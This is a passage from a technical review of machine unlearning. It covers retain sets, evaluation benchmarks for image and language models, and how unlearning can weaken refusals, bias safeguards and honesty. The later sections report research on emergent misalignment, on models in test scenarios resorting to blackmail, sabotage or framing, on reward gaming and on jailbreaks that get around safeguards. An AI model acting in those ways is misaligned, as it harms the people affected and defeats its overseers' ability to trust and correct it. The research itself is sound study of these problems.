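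TRU also needs a forget set with several different items. With only one example, there are no others to protect. If all the examples concern the same person, protecting the others could preserve the facts that the developer wants to remove.

### What would make a diverse retain set unnecessary

A developer wouldn't need a retain set if the forget step changed nothing except the target. The forget gradient would have to be at right angles to the gradient of every other ability. In the model with four weights, changing only the fourth weight would affect only the target. Finding such a change in a real network is much harder, and may be impossible where the target and other abilities depend on the same features.

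Another option is to leave the weights alone and use a separate filter to block requests about the target. This can't damage the model's other knowledge, so the model needs no retain set. But developers would still need to test the filter on varied harmless requests to make sure it doesn't block them, and anyone who could remove the filter could still get the knowledge from the model.

To show that unlearning itself doesn't need a diverse retain set, a retain-free method would have to match the best methods that use one. The methods should be compared when they have removed the target equally well, on abilities that played no part in designing any of them. The comparison should also include training with a narrow retain set, since a retain-free method could beat that and still do worse than training with a diverse one. Neither TRU nor ESD has passed such a test.

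## Testing what survived unlearning

A test can have the same gaps as the retain set. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used three methods to make a language model forget harmful answers. Their retain set was 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. After unlearning, the model's TruthfulQA score rose from 0.560 to between 0.575 and 0.607, depending on the method, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have thought unlearning had improved the model. But on harmless questions about words from the forget set, the average rating of its answers fell from 7.3 out of 10 to between 2.3 and 3.7.

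Some language-model benchmarks supply test questions but no training data. *Position* (2024) warns that people then use the test questions for unlearning, directly or indirectly, which can lead to overfitting. New test questions don't solve the problem if they come from the same source as the retain set. For example, if every retain prompt and every test prompt for an image model describes a person, the scores won't show whether the model can still draw a bridge.

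### From weak checks to strong ones

The following checks go from the weakest to the strongest, using nudity removal as the example:

1. **Training prompts.** A good score shows only that the model can still do what it practised during unlearning.
2. **New values in the same template**, such as new moods and places for a person. The held-out prompts in the 2024 image study were of this kind.
3. **New templates**, such as a newspaper caption about a cyclist. These show whether the model depends on a particular sentence pattern.
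4. **Unrelated captions**, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". These show whether the protection extends beyond people.
5. **Combined prompts**, which ask for something removed and something kept, such as a naked man beside a red bicycle. The model should still draw the bicycle.

A model can pass a later check and fail an earlier one, because unlearning usually does the most harm near the target. For example, it might draw the banana correctly but not the cyclist. A developer should therefore run all five checks and keep their scores separate.

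### Following the rest of the prompt

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their benchmark covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content. It has 16,000 prompts per concept, but that number mostly reflects how thoroughly the benchmark tests removal, since the prompts seem to consist of about 10,000 ordinary requests for the removed concept, 5,000 translated ones and 1,000 adversarial ones.

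Three other tests measure how well the model follows prompts and preserves other concepts:

- General alignment uses 30,000 COCO captions and a model called ImageReward, which rates how well each picture suits its caption.
- Selective alignment uses 1,000 prompts that include the removed concept. A language model lists the other objects in each prompt, and a second model checks whether they appear in the picture.
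- "Pinpoint-ness" uses the 100 dictionary words that CLIP considers closest to the removed concept. The score is the share of pictures that show the requested word, with ten pictures per word.

The table gives averages over the four categories for some of the methods. MACE is a method designed to erase many concepts at once.

| Model | Removed concept appears | FID | General alignment | Selective alignment | Pinpoint-ness |
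|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.649 | 13.2 | 0.172 | 0.564 | 0.592 |
| UCE | 0.250 | 13.8 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 0.535 |
| Concept ablation | 0.301 | 14.2 | 0.127 | 0.601 | 0.528 |
| ESD | 0.143 | 14.5 | −0.082 | 0.548 | 0.260 |
| MACE | 0.148 | 15.3 | −0.345 | 0.566 | 0.306 |

ESD and MACE made the model much worse at drawing the words closest to the removed concept. After Pikachu was removed, for example, the ESD model drew a banana in two pictures out of ten and the MACE model in four, compared with eight for the original model. The banana in the published MACE example is also the wrong colour. Ten pictures are too few to judge a single word reliably, but the averages cover thousands of pictures.

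Selective alignment barely changed, and three of these four methods scored higher than the original model. Moon and colleagues suggest the original model does worse because it also has to fit the removed concept into the image. That makes it a poor baseline for this test, and a fairer comparison would give it the same prompts without the removed concept.

### Related concepts and stray attributes

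In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five methods on their benchmark of 206 concepts in five domains, using 13 metrics. For each erased concept, they directly compared random concepts, usually from the same domain, with the five most similar concepts according to ChatGPT.

Before erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored about 94 per cent both on drawing random objects and on drawing objects similar to the erasure target. After erasure with UCE, it scored 93.4 per cent on random objects and 86.0 per cent on similar ones. After erasure with ESD, the scores were 87.8 and 74.6 per cent. A test with only random objects would have missed most of the damage from UCE.

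ESD also damaged random art styles, lowering their score from 67.5 to 31.3 per cent. The score for similar styles fell from 68.7 to 20.0 per cent. The model probably represents two random painters as more alike than two random household objects.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) also tested attributes. They described 79 everyday objects by size, colour and material. Each attribute had one of three values or was left out, which gave 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They generated four pictures per prompt with each of six methods.

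Accuracy on the concepts to be kept fell from about 92 per cent to between 53 and 68 per cent, and the losses were largest for concepts close to the target. In one example, the target was a blue couch, and after unlearning it, none of the four models shown could draw a blue chair.

The attributes of a removed object also appeared on other objects. A model that had unlearned "couch" might respond to "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" with two blue plants. According to CLIP, the kept object had the removed object's attribute in 35 per cent of the original model's pictures and in 52 to 61 per cent after erasure. Some of this increase may occur because "blue" has nothing else to describe once the couch is gone, rather than because erasure damaged the model's understanding of the prompt. But a user who asked for a green plant next to a blue couch would still be annoyed to get a blue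 plant, and a test that checks only whether the plant is present would count the picture as a success.

### A healthy FID and ignored prompts

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can still combine objects, attributes and relations after unlearning. They tested 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which different methods had removed nudity. They used prompts about colours, shapes, textures, positions, numbers and pairs of objects from two existing benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval.

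ChatGPT also rewrote 200 prompts associated with nudity to remove it, for instance by changing "a naked man" to "a man". These are the closest harmless prompts to the ones the image model was supposed to forget. A question-answering model then checked how well the generated pictures matched the rewritten prompts.

The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the share of GenEval prompts that the model drew correctly. ADV appears to be AdvUnlearn, the adversarial training method.

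| Model | FID | Rewritten prompts | One object | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.87 | 0.273 | 0.925 | 0.351 |
| ACE | 18.34 | 0.233 | 0.938 | 0.343 |
| UCE | 18.24 | 0.268 | 0.928 | 0.268 |
| ESD | 17.96 | 0.248 | 0.903 | 0.240 |
| ADV | 18.48 | 0.097 | 0.931 | 0.199 |
| SalUn | 22.97 | 0.070 | 0.328 | 0.035 |

ADV is the clearest case of a model that failed seriously despite a good FID. Its FID was only 0.61 worse than the original model's, but its score on the rewritten prompts fell by 64.5 per cent. It drew single objects as reliably as before, but its success with two objects fell by 43 per cent. Komaei Koma and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that ADV often left out the object named first.

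SalUn couldn't reliably draw even one object. Its pictures often showed repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, similar to those in the earlier nudity experiment. These prompts weren't limited to people, so the failure extends well beyond the subject of SalUn's retain set.

The paper describes a consistent trade-off between removal and composition, but ACE is an exception. It removed nudity for 99.5 per cent of the prompts, and its GenEval average was slightly higher than the original model's (0.466 against 0.459). However, it still lost 15 per cent on the rewritten prompts.

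Some of the smaller changes are hard to interpret. Shape scores rose in 11 of the 17 models, by as much as 18.5 per cent, though removing nudity is unlikely to have made them better at shapes. Several methods scored 38.5 per cent lower than the original model on GenEval's position test, but the original got only 3.3 per cent of those prompts right, so the test can't show much about what unlearning destroyed.

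FID can improve while the model gets worse. When Moon and colleagues used MACE to remove intellectual property, FID improved from 13.20 to 12.99, but general alignment fell from 0.172 to −0.007 and pinpoint-ness from 0.578 to 0.383. In the *EMMA* art-style test, ESD improved FID from 111.1 to 86.4 but lost most of the other styles. Wei and colleagues measured FID against ordinary photographs, so a model that produced photographs instead of paintings would probably score better.

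The supplement to *EMMA* compares three automatic classifiers with human labels. The best one agreed with people at a rate of 0.97 on pictures from the original model, but only 0.68 on pictures from erased models. CLIP's agreement fell from 0.965 to 0.507. Comparing the original and erased models this way isn't quite fair, because the erased models also received indirect descriptions and the original didn't. Even so, a developer should label a sample of the unlearned model's pictures by hand before trusting a classifier's figures.

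### Two questions in one prompt

Most tests of language models ask about forgotten and retained facts separately. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, put one question of each kind in the same prompt and tried both orders. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer they contained. If $R$ is the average score on the retain questions and $F$ the average on the forget questions, then

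$$\text{SEPS} = \max(R - F,\, 0)$$

A model that scores 0.7 on the retain questions and 0.2 on the forget questions has a SEPS of 0.5. A model that refuses every question has a SEPS of zero, as does one that answers both sets equally well.

They tested ten existing combinations of forget and retain losses on TOFU, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With one per cent of TOFU's authors removed, the best SEPS was 0.279. One method, which makes the model's predictions on forget questions as random as possible, scored 0.717 for utility and 0.969 for forgetting when the questions were asked separately, but its SEPS was 0.040.

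Models unlearned with gradient ascent and similar methods, which don't train a particular replacement answer, treated the whole prompt as something to forget. When a prompt contained both a forget question and a retain question, the model answered the retain question about as badly as it answered forget questions on their own.

Models trained to say "I don't know" often refused the second question when a prompt contained two retain questions. When a prompt contained two forget questions, they revealed more in their first answer than when asked only one. Jeung and colleagues call this overfitting to single questions. Every prompt during unlearning had contained one question and one answer, and the models had apparently learned to handle only that format. A retain set can therefore cover many subjects and still lack variety in prompt format.

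*BLUR* (2025) also combines forget and retain questions and reports worse answers to the retain questions. When it instead inserts forget-set material into MMLU questions, RMU performs worse but most other methods are relatively unaffected. The results therefore depend on the unlearning method and on how the test mixes the two kinds of content.

### Training on mixed prompts

Jeung and colleagues' remedy is to train on prompts that contain both a retain question and a forget question. In the version called MP-IDK, the model learns to answer the retain question correctly and to answer "I don't know" to the forget question. The questions appear in both orders, so the model can't rely on position. Another version, MP-ME, makes the model's predictions random on the forget part of the prompt and keeps them close to the original model's everywhere else.

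When one per cent of the authors were removed, MP-IDK raised the best SEPS score from 0.279 to 0.550. MP-ME reached 0.176, more than any other method without a fixed replacement answer. The next table compares MP-IDK with IDK+AP, the strongest existing method. IDK+AP also teaches the model to refuse forget questions, but its retain term favours the original answer over a refusal. The utility and forgetting scores come from questions asked one at a time. Some of MP-IDK's figures are calculated from the paper's component scores.

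| Authors removed | Method | Utility | Forgetting | SEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | IDK+AP | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 1% | MP-IDK | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 5% | IDK+AP | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 5% | MP-IDK | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 10% | IDK+AP | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 10% | MP-IDK | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Mixed training always improved SEPS, but utility and forgetting sometimes fell by more than the paper's phrase "slightly lower" suggests. With five per cent of the authors removed, utility on single questions fell to about a third of IDK+AP's. Much of that drop comes from one component, word overlap with the right answer, which was only 0.08. A language model judging the same answers gave them 0.58. With ten per cent removed, the larger drop was in forgetting. Including some single questions in the training might help, but the paper doesn't test this.

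The improvement extended to longer prompts. Jeung and colleagues combined one, two or four retain questions with one, two or four forget questions, in both orders, making 180 prompts. Most existing methods answered or refused everything, while both mixed-prompt methods still distinguished retain questions from forget questions. Those two methods had trained models on only two questions at a time, so the models hadn't just learned one fixed layout. The questions still came from TOFU's forget and retain sets, so this test doesn't show whether the benefit extends to new subjects.

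### Searching for knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues searched in two ways for harmless questions that the original model could answer well but the unlearned model couldn't. They call these failures knowledge holes.

The "adjacent" questions were harmless questions that a language model wrote about keywords picked from the forget set. If a forget example explained how to mix a bomb, an adjacent question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. This method produced 161 usable questions for the harmful-answer experiments and 105 for an RMU model that had unlearned WMDP's biological material.

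For "latent" questions, they trained another language model to find failures by trial and error:

1. The question-writing model proposed a question, and the unlearned model answered it.
2. A judge gave ten points if the question was valid and the answer was gibberish, fewer points for better answers, and none if the question was invalid.
3. The question-writing model learned from the points, with a bonus for variety.
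4. The researchers kept the questions that earned ten points, then removed invalid ones, near-duplicates and any that the forget set could answer.

This left between 75 and 350 questions per method. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after unlearning. The first three columns are ratings out of 10, and MMLU is a percentage. MT-Bench is a standard test with open-ended questions. The LLMU method combines gradient ascent, training on mismatched answers, and a retain loss.

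| Method | Adjacent | Latent | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3, 3.5 | 5.9, 1.1 | 6.7, 5.1 | 53.5, 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions kept close | 7.3, 2.3 | 6.1, 1.1 | 6.7, 5.5 | 53.5, 51.6 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 7.3, 3.7 | 6.2, 1.2 | 6.7, 6.0 | 53.5, 53.6 |
| RMU | 7.8, 4.5 | 7.7, 1.0 | 7.3, 7.0 | 58.5, 57.4 |

MMLU scores showed almost none of this damage. The RMU model lost only 1.1 points, yet it couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model may still pick the right option when it can no longer write a proper answer. MT-Bench, which requires written answers, showed more of the damage in the other three models.

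In the paper, the RMU model's answers to 98.7 per cent of the latent questions got the lowest possible rating. The search kept those questions because the model had failed on them, so the figure doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. The adjacent questions give a better idea, because the researchers wrote them without looking at the unlearned model's answers. Between 32 and 75 per cent of the answers to those questions got the lowest rating, depending on the unlearning method.

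Adding the discovered questions to the retain set helped only a little. Ko, Just and colleagues repeated LLMU unlearning with 600 latent questions, 100 adjacent ones and 117 from TruthfulQA. The average rating on the latent questions rose only from 1.1 to 2.2, and they found new failures when they searched again. After two more rounds, they were still finding questions with an average rating of about 1.1. The rating on adjacent questions went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7.

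The retain set stayed at 817 questions throughout, so the new questions replaced 700 from TruthfulQA. Removing those 700 may have caused some of the new gaps. Retraining the unlearned model on the discovered questions worked better for those questions, but it brought back harmful answers at a rate of 10 or 90 per cent, depending on the loss function.

A follow-up, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that models that accept images as well as text may also have holes in their visual knowledge. Unlearning images of weapons, for example, might make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment. The paper's test mostly covers text, so this is still a guess.

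### Judging a retain set

A developer who wants to know whether a retain set did its job could proceed as follows:

1. **Hold out whole subjects before training.** The test should have close neighbours of the target, more distant subjects, new templates and combined prompts. For language models, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* tests separately for questions that share the forget questions' form and questions that share their names or terms. *PreUnlearn* (2026) predicts damage before unlearning from signals such as closeness in meaning and shared wording, which could help in choosing the neighbours.
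2. **Keep one test set for the end.** Once a developer has added failed questions to the retain set, those questions can no longer serve as an independent test.
3. **Run the original model on everything.** Tests that it nearly always fails should be left out. Where possible, several random seeds will show how much the scores vary by chance.
4. **Compare retain sets at the same level of forgetting.** Otherwise, the better score may simply belong to the model that forgot less.
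5. **Measure each drop from the original model.** For images, compare text-image alignment, single objects, pairs of objects and neighbouring concepts, with FID as an extra check on realism. For language models, compare written answers as well as multiple-choice scores.
6. **Look at the outputs.** Averages can hide repeated backgrounds, missing objects and refusals of harmless questions.

Overfitting should make the drop on new prompts larger than the drop on the retain prompts. If $O$ is the original model's score and $U$ the unlearned model's, the difference is

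$$(O_{\text{new}} - U_{\text{new}}) - (O_{\text{retain}} - U_{\text{retain}})$$

Suppose the original model scores 0.35 on both retain prompts and prompts about new subjects, and the unlearned model scores 0.34 and 0.29. The drops are 0.01 and 0.06, a difference of 0.05, so the retain set did little to protect performance on subjects it doesn't cover.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Retain prompts do well, and new subjects do much worse | Overfitting or poor coverage |
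| Unrelated prompts produce things that resemble the retain set | Overfitting |
| Single questions do well, and two questions together fail | Overfitting to the prompt format |
| Neighbours do badly, and distant subjects do well | Local damage from the forget term |
| Everything drops by a similar amount, including retain prompts | General damage |

Unlearning usually does local damage in language models. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, wrote 352,961 questions at different distances from WMDP's biological topics and tested eight unlearning methods. With every method, accuracy fell most near the target and less further away. The shape of this decline differed between methods but hardly changed from one base model to another. An equal drop at every distance would be a warning that the forget term had damaged the model more generally.

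Overfitting and general damage can also occur together. To tell them apart, the developer can repeat the unlearning with a different retain set of the same size and stop at the same level of forgetting. If the performance losses shrink or move to other subjects, the retain set was at least partly responsible. If they stay the same, the forget term is the more likely cause.

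## Keeping safety behaviour intact in a language model

A language model can keep its knowledge through unlearning and still become less safe. It might answer MMLU questions as well as before but start helping with requests that it used to refuse. Ko and colleagues studied image generators, so we can't tell from their results whether varied retain data would prevent this in a language model.

There is little direct evidence on refusals. Unlearning can weaken them outside the domain it targets, and retain data from the affected domains can restore some of them. It is still unclear whether varied retain data helps more than narrow data, because no published study seems to compare their effects on refusal scores.

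### Unlearning refusals in one domain

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, made models stop refusing requests in a single domain. A company might want this for a medical chatbot that declines too many medical questions. They used two open models of about seven billion parameters, Mistral and Qwen, and two target domains, cybersecurity and physical safety.

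For cybersecurity, they gave each model 1,400 prompts and kept the ones it refused, 620 for Mistral and 700 for Qwen. For physical safety they used 637 prompts. The prompts and the models' own refusals formed the forget set, and NPO made those refusals less likely:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + \rho^{\beta})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a refusal, divided by the probability the original model gives it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The two probabilities are equal at first, so the loss starts at $(2/\beta)\log 2$ and falls towards zero as the refusal becomes less likely.

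The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead. When Mushtaq and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights on the physical-safety refusals, Qwen still refused some questions, but wrote the refusals as computer code. Asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, it produced a web server's "403 Forbidden" page. They had to train all of Qwen's weights to get real answers.

Removing cybersecurity refusals did fairly limited damage to refusals in other domains. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 67 to 6 per cent for cybersecurity and from 94 to 64 per cent for physical safety, but by no more than about six points in any other domain. Qwen's largest side effect was a ten-point drop in its refusal rate for sensitive content.

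Removing physical-safety refusals had a much larger effect. The table gives the refusal scores for that experiment, in per cent, and the results of adding retain data. For bias and toxicity, the score appears to count every answer that the judge, another language model, didn't find biased or toxic.

| Domain | Mistral, original | Mistral, unlearned | Mistral, with retain data | Qwen, original | Qwen, unlearned | Qwen, with retain data |
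|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

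In one bias question, a user with a Buddhist friend and a Muslim friend asked which was a religious extremist. The original Qwen replied that the information didn't support calling either one an extremist. After unlearning, it suggested that the Muslim friend might be the stricter one, even though nothing in the forget set was about religion.

This was not apparent from the MMLU scores, which fell by only 1.1 points for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen after unlearning. Stable scores were partly guaranteed, because the training procedure selected a version of each model whose score on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3 per cent.

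Some of the lost refusals were unwarranted. The original Qwen refused 51.5 per cent of a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and the unlearned model refused 10.5 per cent. Unlearning seems to have reduced a general tendency to refuse, which would also explain why the effect spread.

Mushtaq and colleagues looked for a way to predict how the damage would spread. In the original Mistral, they computed a typical direction of internal activity for each target domain, then measured how closely prompts from the other domains matched it. The cybersecurity direction mostly matched physical-safety prompts, while the physical-safety direction overlapped with every other domain. These overlaps fit the damage they found. A developer could use the same measurement to decide which domains need retained refusals, although two targets are limited evidence for a general rule.

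### What the retain data restored

The retain set contained equal numbers of refusals from each of the other domains, along with harmless general instructions. Mushtaq and colleagues trained on it with the ordinary loss, tried one, two or three retain examples for each forget example, and reported the best results.

Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered completely, but it regained only 17 of the 57 points it had lost for bias. Qwen regained 42 of 80 points for cybersecurity, 8 of 38 for bias and none of the 7 for privacy. Refusals in the target domain stayed low in both models, so the retain data did little to undo the forgetting.

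The incomplete recovery may be due more to the forget term than to the retain set. Mushtaq and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers. With the same kind of retain data, this method brought Mistral's bias score from 45.0 back up to 96.0, almost its original value, while physical-safety refusals fell even lower than with unlearning. The retained examples were evidently good enough to protect the model's behaviour on bias under a different loss.

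The retain set drew on all the other domains in the test, so the experiment can't show whether it would protect refusals in a domain it omits. A better test would hold one domain out and compare two retain sets of the same size, one with refusals from a single other domain and one with refusals from all five that remain. If variety protects refusals in general, the more varied set should preserve more refusals in the held-out domain. The experimenter would need to rotate the domains and compare models at the same refusal rate in the target domain.

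Response length could mislead such a test. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained models to misbehave and then to behave well again. The models seemed to recover quickly, but most of the apparent recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. Refusals tend to be short, so a retain set full of them might partly teach a model to give short answers. Mushtaq and colleagues may have reduced this problem by using harmless instructions, but they don't report response lengths.

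### When the target is knowledge

Most developers use unlearning to remove facts rather than refusals. Mushtaq and colleagues' forget set consisted of refusals, so it is not surprising that other refusals weakened too. Their results don't show that unlearning other material, such as a set of novels, would make a model start explaining how to make weapons.

Some evidence suggests that one kind of knowledge unlearning can affect refusals. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studies methods in the same family as RMU. When the experimenters changed the model's activations using a direction linked to refusal, the model unlearned hazardous knowledge, but one version also made it refuse harmless instructions and another made it stop refusing harmful ones. They chose that direction to affect refusals, so the result doesn't show that RMU's usual random direction has the same effect. They also detected refusals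 by searching for stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", which would miss Qwen's "403 Forbidden" page.

Unlearning can damage honesty as well as refusal. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) tests whether models are still honest after unlearning WMDP's hazardous knowledge. Using questions from both the forget and retain sets, it checks whether a model recognises what it knows and reports this faithfully. Every existing method it tested failed in at least one respect. A model that invents an answer about a forgotten virus might score well on forgetting, but "I don't know" would serve the user better.

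Some developers use unlearning to make a model safer. *DualOptim+* (2026) treats 2,000 safety instructions as the forget set and 20,000 general instructions as the retain set. With the paper's method, the model refused 28.1 per cent of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test, compared with 29.2 and 30.3 per cent for two related methods. These results compare training methods, so they provide no evidence about the choice of retain data. A model can fail by refusing harmless requests as well as by answering harmful ones, so a developer should test both.

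*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) uses the retain set to specify the one domain a model should keep, and makes the model forget everything else, on the grounds that nobody can list every harmful request. When a model instead unlearned a list of harmful questions, attacks using those questions almost never succeeded, but jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) worked much more often than against the exclusive method. This result favours broad forgetting, which would suit a model with a single job but not one that people expect to keep its general abilities.

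### Safety examples in ordinary fine-tuning

Developers also mix safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning. These examples resemble a retain set, but fine-tuning has no forget term, so the results apply only loosely to unlearning.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on bad code or bad legal, medical or security advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. To prevent this, they added harmless instructions and answers from a large general collection. They compared random examples with examples that they selected using a score:

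$$s = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

$L_{\text{aligned}}$ is a well-behaved model's loss on the answer, $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ prevents very small losses from dominating. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an answer with $L_{\text{aligned}} = 1.0$ and $\bar L_{\text{mis}} = 1.6$ scores 0.6, while one with losses of 2.0 and 2.2 scores 0.1. The method ranks the first answer higher because the misaligned models predict it much less well than the well-behaved model does. None of the misaligned models was trained on the dataset under test.

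Random examples reduced the wider misbehaviour only moderately and made the model's answers less coherent, especially when many were used. Examples selected by score did better, but many of the highest-scoring ones were refusals, which led to more incoherent answers to general questions. Selecting by the same score but leaving out the refusals gave the best results overall.

The random examples covered a wide range of subjects, so variety alone wasn't enough. The selected examples worked better because they were the ones that misaligned models handled worst. This is similar to adversarial preservation for image models, which protects whichever concept has changed most. A developer could score candidate retain examples the same way, but nobody seems to have tested this alongside an unlearning loss.

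When choosing which safety examples to retain, the kind of task may matter more than the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models trained to misbehave in one task, such as tutoring, still misbehaved a good deal when only the subject changed. They misbehaved much less when the task changed, even if the subjects were similar. Chang and Lee found a comparable pattern when models forget facts, with performance dropping most on questions that had the same form as the forgotten ones. It therefore seems sensible to retain safety examples from several kinds of request, such as advice, tutoring and criticism. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* also suggests that training can reverse narrow misbehaviour without matching the data that caused it, so a retain set may not need an example of every possible failure.

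### Indirect evidence from alignment training

Work on alignment training in general can help show how far good behaviour spreads beyond a model's training examples, although it involves neither a forget set nor a retain set.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tested whether a model in fictional situations would use blackmail or sabotage, or frame someone for a crime, to reach a goal. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. However, training directly on situations like the test didn't improve results on separate, broader audits.

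A much smaller dataset, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test scores just as much. It also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit. Variety doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

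Kutasov and colleagues also tested variety more directly. The existing safety training covered many topics, but most examples were simple chats with little or no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They left the users' requests unchanged, wrote more varied system prompts and added descriptions of tools that the model didn't need. Scores on the blackmail and sabotage tests then improved slightly but significantly faster. This suggests varying the format of safety examples in a retain set as well as their topics. Jeung and colleagues' results with two questions in one prompt also suggest this.

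Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If safety training covers only some contexts, a retain set drawn from the same data is likely to have the same gaps.

OpenAI's results are more encouraging. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, its researchers added to training a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved scores on tests of deception and reward gaming, and training without health or science data still improved scores on the health tests.

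Training on a single subject can therefore improve behaviour on others, at least when it rewards a general trait. A retain set of refusals might not have this effect, because "I can't help with that" shows very little about why the model should decline. Refusals that give reasons might preserve more safety behaviour. A worthwhile test would use the same prompts with two versions of each refusal, one with reasons and one without.
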